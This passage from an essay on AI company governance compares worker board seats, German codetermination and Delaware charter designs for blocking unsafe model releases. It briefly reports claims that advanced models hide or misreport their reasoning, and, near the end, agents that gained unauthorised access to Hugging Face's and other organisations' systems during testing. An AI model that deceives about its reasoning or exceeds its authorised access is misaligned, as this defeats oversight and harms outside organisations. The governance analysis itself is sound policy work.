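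An AI company's committee could probably discuss whether a model is safe to release, since that is not a working condition. Its legal position would be less certain if it also proposed giving testers more time or protecting them from dismissal, although its work might depend on both. A committee with real authority to decide such matters may be lawful, because it is then doing management's job instead of bargaining with management. But AI researchers who gained real control over releases might lose their right to union bargaining. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that professors at Yeshiva University had so much influence over academic policy that they counted as managers, so the university did not have to bargain with their union.

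### Chrysler and United Airlines

American workers have gained board seats mainly when their employers needed money from them. Chrysler was close to bankruptcy in 1979, and the United Auto Workers (UAW) accepted large cuts in pay and benefits to help save it. In return, the union's president, Douglas Fraser, joined the board in 1980. Fraser stayed out of discussions about bargaining with the union. His successor as union president, Owen Bieber, took over the seat but lost it in 1991, when Chrysler made its board smaller. The UAW regained a seat in 1998, after Chrysler merged with the German carmaker Daimler-Benz, because the German metalworkers' union gave up one of the seats German law guaranteed it.

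At United Airlines, pilots, machinists and non-union staff agreed in 1994 to about $4.9 billion in pay cuts and other savings in exchange for 55% of the company's shares. These groups chose three of the 12 directors, so they had much less control of the board than the employees at Banca Popolare di Milano. Pilots still had a reason to fight for higher pay, because they would receive all of any raise they won but share the damage to the company with the other shareholders. During a contract dispute in the summer of 2000, many pilots refused overtime, and United cancelled thousands of flights.

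In October 2001 the chief executive, James Goodwin, warned staff that United would "perish" unless it stopped losing money. The unions demanded his removal, and he resigned within weeks. United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the employees' shares became almost worthless. The attacks of September 11, 2001, had badly damaged the airline industry, so the bankruptcy doesn't prove that employee ownership failed. But Goodwin's departure shows that powerful employees can remove an executive who brings bad news. AI staff might do the same to a chief executive who proposed a long pause.

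Both arrangements were about pay and the company's survival, so they are weak evidence of whether worker directors would protect the public. But Chrysler's experience suggests that AI staff should get any board seat written into the charter, in terms that management can't change alone.

### Unions and staff committees

Staff can also organise without a board seat. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London employees were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's work for the Israeli government and to its decision to drop a pledge not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance. British law can force an employer to recognise a union with enough support, but only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. A DeepMind union recognised this way could raise military contracts, but Google would not have to negotiate about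 them.

In *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, proposes worker-run committees at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The committees would have a say in decisions that managers now make alone. They would include support staff and people who check product quality as well as star engineers, which would bring in people who have seen different failures and own fewer shares. *Shared Code* also warns that employees may lack the information they need, and that nobody can rely on them to serve the public when a few of them stand to become rich.

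The Collective Intelligence Project's example of shared power is Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. The project expects employees to gain control of the board over time. But Ginkgo's founders are employees too, and they hold many of these shares, so an AI company that copied the plan might give more power to its founders than to the people who test its models. The extra votes also didn't protect jobs at Ginkgo, which announced in 2024 that it would cut at least a third of its workforce.

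### Who would get a vote

Most employees of a large AI company don't work on safety. Suppose a company has 6,000 employees, 300 of whom test models for danger, and staff elect seven directors from competing lists. Under the proportional method that Germany uses, a list is certain to win a seat only with more than an eighth of the votes. If everyone votes, the testers would need about 450 votes from other staff to be sure of a seat. Other researchers might support them, but a list that promised a higher share price could attract more votes. The company could reserve a seat for safety staff, as German law does for managerial staff. However, managers decide who works on safety, so they could influence that election by moving people between teams.

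Contractors would usually have no vote. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI through an outsourcing company. People who do this kind of work may be the first to see a model produce something dangerous, and they don't own shares in the developer. But they depend on contracts that the developer can end at short notice, so complaining would be a large risk for them.

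Under German law, workers hired through a temporary employment agency can vote for worker directors if the company is using them for more than three months, but employees of an outside firm that sells the company a service can't. Worker directors might reduce the number of people excluded this way over time, because Jäger and colleagues found that German companies with worker directors outsourced less. An AI company that hired its labellers directly would give them a vote and a safer way to report what they see.

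### When AI does more of the work

AI staff have influence mostly because their companies can't do without them, as OpenAI's board couldn't in 2023. But this could change quickly. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. A company whose AI agents did most of the research might be able to keep running after losing half its staff, so a threat to leave would have less effect.

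Rules based on headcount would also stop working as intended. A trillion-dollar company with 1,500 employees would fall below the German threshold for giving workers half the seats. Revenue or computing power would be a better measure of how much oversight a company needs.

The remaining staff might know less, too. Someone who supervises 200 agents may only have read their reports, and could then tell the board less about the training code than someone who wrote it. Some of the people who spoke to Mills said the most advanced models already hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. A staff director would then depend on the models for information, much as a German supervisory board depends on its managers.

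Staff who want board seats have a reason to ask for them soon. McGaughey's history of codetermination suggests that workers won lasting rights when employers were temporarily weak and unions were united. AI researchers have bargaining power now, but so far they have mostly used it to write letters, change jobs and, once, bring back a chief executive.

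## What would a two-tier board at an AI company look like?

If a company like OpenAI copied the German board exactly, its shareholder representatives could still approve a model that every worker director thought unsafe, as long as they voted together. To protect the public better, the company would have to change who settles a tie, who can dismiss the head of safety, and how early the board gets a say. A Delaware company could write nearly all of this into its charter today, but only a law could impose it on a company that didn't want it.

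### Harrison Carter's proposal

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review note by Carter (2026), makes the proposal closest to the German model. Carter wants Delaware to create a new class of company, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, with a management board and a separate technical oversight board. The law would define each board's powers, require AI systems to pass "development gates", and place enforceable obligations on the company. Carter argues that companies have gaps in accountability between boards and managers, depend too much on their funders, and cannot enforce their own safety promises under commercial pressure. On this view, a voluntary arrangement like Anthropic's trust is too weak.

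The name "technical oversight board" suggests members chosen for their technical knowledge. Who chose them would still matter, since American banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the 2008 crisis.

A gate is a point that a project cannot pass without someone's approval. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a strict version for a single large AI project. Before each new stage, developers would have to make an affirmative safety case, a documented argument that going ahead is safe. If nobody could make a convincing argument, the project would stop. The project's board would consist of technical experts with binding authority, and either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At OpenAI, by contrast, a release goes ahead unless a committee intervenes.

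But experts don't agree on how much evidence is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects such judgments to stay contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. A supervisory board could apply this limit by approving a research computing budget every quarter. It could check how many chips the company uses much more easily than it could check a safety argument, though the company could still use those chips dangerously.

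Carter's AIC is unrelated to the "artificial intelligence company", also called an AIC, that a Delaware committee proposed in the summer of 2026. The committee's version would let AI agents run a business inside a new legal form. The proposal's supporters want a defined entity that can be held legally responsible and made to pay damages, according to Fortune (2026).

### Proposals that keep a single board

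Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their existing board. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and regard the companies' unusual structures as full of conflicts. A committee is simple to set up, and its members see the executives at ordinary board meetings. But it can be no more independent than the board it comes from. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually get board seats in return for their money, and together often hold most of the votes. In one Delaware case, a single firm held more than 65% of a start-up's stock and controlled its board. At a company like that, investors would also choose the safety committee's members, unless the law set rules about who could join.

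*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes an older and smaller proposal. Internal auditors would check whether a company's risk management works and report directly to the board. Schuett uses a framework with three "lines". At an AI developer, the first line would build the AI model, the second would advise and challenge the first, and the auditors would be the third. The auditors might check whether testers got the two weeks that company policy promised them. Whistleblowers could also go to the auditors. Schuett concedes that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that the benefit depends on how well they spot bad practice. Auditors also have no power to stop a release.

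In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them.

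Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), partly answers that objection. It outlines a law with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. In the details Lifland quotes, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would then examine the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.

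This plan gives the power to refuse to the government instead of a board, but it would work well alongside a supervisory board. Evaluators could tell the board things that managers leave out, and the board could act on them before a regulator started an investigation. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that evaluators can only warn if neither the government nor a board has the power to refuse. They argue that control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and who are accountable if they fail to.

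### What a Delaware charter can do already

Delaware's corporation statute lets a charter transfer powers from the board to other people, who then take on the duties that go with those powers. A company could therefore keep an ordinary board to run the business and give a second body the power to appoint the chief executive and block releases. The charter could bar anyone from sitting on both. Staff could elect some members through a special class of shares, and the chair could have an extra vote to break ties.

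Since 2024, a Delaware company has also been able to agree by contract not to take certain steps without a particular shareholder's consent. Jackson (2026), in *What is the solution to corporate imperialism?*, counts such agreements among the legal changes that seem to help insiders concentrate power. But a trust with a single share could use such a contract to get a veto over model releases.

A direct veto gives more control than the right to choose directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, argued that a nonprofit would have less power to defend the mission if it only controlled the company's shares than if it managed the company itself.

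A charter binds only one company, though, and people outside that company usually cannot enforce it. In a listed public benefit corporation, shareholders must normally own about $2 million of stock together to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. A person injured by a model cannot bring that claim. OpenAI's parent is a charity, which gave two attorneys general the leverage to demand conditions. Delaware's attorney general called this "a long and intensive negotiation" (Delaware News, 2025). Anthropic has no charity above it, so Delaware would probably need a statute to get similar terms.

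A statute could also require two boards at every large developer and let the attorney general enforce their duties. But companies could escape a Delaware statute by reincorporating in another state. The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, wherever its offices are, and a company can move mainly by a vote of its board and shareholders. Jackson notes that Tesla's shareholders endorsed its move to Texas. In 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court made leaving easier when it ruled on TripAdvisor's move to Nevada, where directors face less risk of being sued. It held that the business judgment rule protects such a decision if the directors are not trying to escape a particular claim. Delaware also gets more than a quarter of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, so its legislators have a strong reason not to antagonize them.

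A company that adopts a second board voluntarily can require that board's consent for any move to another state. To reach companies that never adopt one, a law has to apply based on where they do business instead of where they are incorporated, as California's SB 53 does. A federal law could do this for the whole country. Amodei says such a law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). It would be difficult to pass because, although Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

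### An illustration: one release at a company of OpenAI's size

The events in this example are invented, but the headcounts and shareholdings are real. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. If German law had applied and counted all of them, they would have had a third of the supervisory board's seats. By mid-2025 OpenAI had about 3,000 employees, enough for half the seats on a board of 12.

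Shareholders would elect six members. The workers' six would be three ordinary employees, one member of the managerial staff, and two union nominees. Few AI researchers belong to a union, so the charter would have to let another body, such as a staff association, nominate those two.

Copying Germany would also weaken the OpenAI Foundation, which now chooses all the company's directors. Under German rules it would have only 26% of the votes, and other investors could outvote it on all six shareholder seats. This example assumes that they do.

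On day 1, testers find that a nearly finished model sometimes helps a user do something dangerous. A proper fix would take four months. The managers would rather release the model now and monitor its users more closely.

Under the supervisory board's rules, all 12 members must receive the full results of every test for dangerous capabilities within two days, but they may not understand them. *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*, a Law360 article by lawyers from Alston & Bird, says that most companies using AI lack directors who are fluent in it. Judging a frontier model is much harder than overseeing an office chatbot. The company could fill more seats with specialists, but there are few of them, and many have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Paul Christiano, for example, has served on the oversight bodies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could explain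 the results without taking up any seats, if their contract lets them talk to the board without a manager present. The board would then rely heavily on the evaluators, so it should hire and dismiss them itself.

The results would also be valuable to competitors and criminals. Members need to know what the model did and how often, but they rarely need the exact prompts that made it misbehave and never need its weights. The company could keep the most dangerous details in a reading room. Staff directors are a particular worry because AI researchers often move to competitors, and California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid this. The company would have to rely on confidentiality agreements, which are hard to police. Stricter secrecy would also make it harder for staff directors to ask colleagues whether a report is right. As a compromise for recording decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues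 suggest letting the supervisor read the full record and giving the public a summary that shows who decided and whether anyone objected.

The by-laws require the supervisory board's consent for major releases. The managers ask for it on day 3, and the board votes on day 17, after the two weeks German boards normally get to read reports. A company can plan for a two-week wait before releasing a major model, but not before every small update. It could require consent only when a model beats an earlier one by a set margin, and exempt changes that only tighten safeguards. Managers might then split one large improvement into five small ones that each stay under the margin. To prevent this, the rule should compare each model with the last one the board approved, not the last one the company released.

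The charter also has to settle what happens if the board misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, managers gain by sending the board long papers late. If it counts as refusal, a board that can't decide stops the company from going ahead.

At the meeting, all six shareholder representatives vote for the release and all six worker directors vote against it, so the motion fails 6 to 6. The board votes again and ties again. The chair then uses the casting vote, and the release passes 7 to 6. Although the worker directors are well informed and vote together, their opposition only leads to a second vote.

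### What members would risk by voting

People might refuse to join such a board if a wrong vote could ruin them. Under Delaware law this is unlikely, because the business judgment rule protects directors there too, as *AI In The C-Suite* explains. Shareholders can bring a Caremark claim against directors for failing to oversee the company at all, but they must show bad faith. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided such a claim about AI risk. A charter that creates a second board should state whether its members get the same protection from damages as ordinary directors.

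With so much protection, members have little legal reason to be strict. Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with AI legislation. That would help a little, because harm to strangers would more often cost the company money, and its board has a duty to prevent such losses.

A statute could go further and make members personally answerable for disasters, but then they might refuse to approve anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They would instead judge a decision by what people knew at the time. Before a release, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. A member could then defend a decision that turned out badly if they had answered a warning in writing, but not if they had ignored it. Members would need time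 to write these records, and some would write mainly to protect themselves.

### If the board refuses

Now suppose that one shareholder representative abstains. The release fails 6 to 5, and the managers ask the shareholders to overrule the board. German law requires 30 days' notice, so the vote can't take place before day 47. Even if the shareholders overrule the board, the delay gives the testers an extra month to work on their four-month fix.

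The managers need three quarters of the votes cast to override the board's refusal. If every share has one vote, the Foundation's 26% is just enough to stop them, because the other shareholders together have only 74%. The Foundation would have no say over the board but could uphold the board's refusals. It would lose that power if OpenAI issued enough new shares to reduce the Foundation's stake to 24%, unless other shareholders voted with it.

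At Anthropic the same rule would favor management, because the founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions. Even if nobody else supported the release, opponents would need more than 16.7% of all the votes to uphold a refusal, or about a third of the votes the founders don't control. That could be hard to reach, because many small shareholders never vote.

If the company left out the override, investors would have no orderly way to reverse a mistaken refusal and would probably ask for something in return, such as the right to replace the members.

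### The same release with a neutral member

Suppose the company uses the coal and steel rules instead, with five members from each side, one neutral member and no casting vote.

| How the benches vote on the release | 12 members, chair breaks ties | 11 members, one neutral |
|---|---|---|
| All shareholder representatives for, all worker directors against | Approved | The neutral member decides |
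| The same, but one shareholder representative abstains | Refused | Refused |
| The same, but one worker director votes for | Approved | Approved |

The neutral member therefore changes the result only when each bench votes as a bloc against the other. If the neutral member is then undecided and abstains, the vote is 5 to 5 and the release fails, which suits a decision the company can't reverse.

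The neutral member would also be under great pressure, because executives, investors and staff would all lobby that one person. To form an independent view, the member would need a full-time salary and a few expert assistants, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Finding the right person would be harder. If the two benches chose together, as in Germany, both might want someone who rarely delays a product. An outside body, such as a government safety institute, could supply a list of candidates instead, but a government that wanted faster AI development could then fill the list with people who agreed with it.

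Investors would also be worse off, because they could no longer count on winning by voting together. German coal and steel companies have operated this way since 1951, but they did not have to raise tens of billions of dollars at a time.

### The same release with a protected safety director

Another option is to keep the 12-member supervisory board and add a safety director to the management board, modelled on the labour director in coal and steel companies. The safety director would run the tests, and any four of the six worker directors could block that person's appointment or dismissal.

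When the testers find the problem, the safety director argues against the release and loses 4 to 1 on the management board. The chief executive wants to replace the safety director with someone more agreeable before the supervisory board meets, and all six shareholder representatives support this. Four worker directors vote against the replacement, so the safety director stays and presents the test results to the supervisory board in person. The release can still pass 7 to 6, but the shareholder representatives would have to approve it after hearing a member of management warn against it. One of them may then abstain, which would be enough to stop the release.

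This design would upset investors less than a neutral member would, because investors would still win a tie. But managers could move important tests to another department, so the by-laws would have to define the safety director's job carefully. An incompetent safety director who was popular with staff would be hard to remove. Worker representatives could also block a strict candidate because they own shares and want the next release to go well.

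The company could also require the safety director's signature on every release. The safety director could then block a release alone, so the worker directors' power over that manager's job would matter far more.

### Risks before any release

None of these votes would have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. After the incident became public, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

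A supervisory board that wanted to prevent such accidents would need consent rights over large training runs, tests that give agents powerful tools, and the first internal use of a much stronger model. It would also need prompt reports of anything the engineers couldn't explain, since in May nobody at OpenAI knew the traffic was important. Engineers see strange behavior all the time, so the board would receive many false alarms and would probably need a small permanent staff to sort through them.

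Amodei's speed limit would make this easier, because a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The board could examine the model during that time without causing further delay. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The wait slows research by design. Lifland's median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a wait of 14 days by about two weeks.

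The board must also keep up with the pace of development. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every 30 days, but a proper check takes 45 days and its checkers can handle only one model at a time. Every 360 days, it will build 12 models and have time to check only eight. The board can pay for more checkers, make the company wait, or let it use models that nobody has finished checking.
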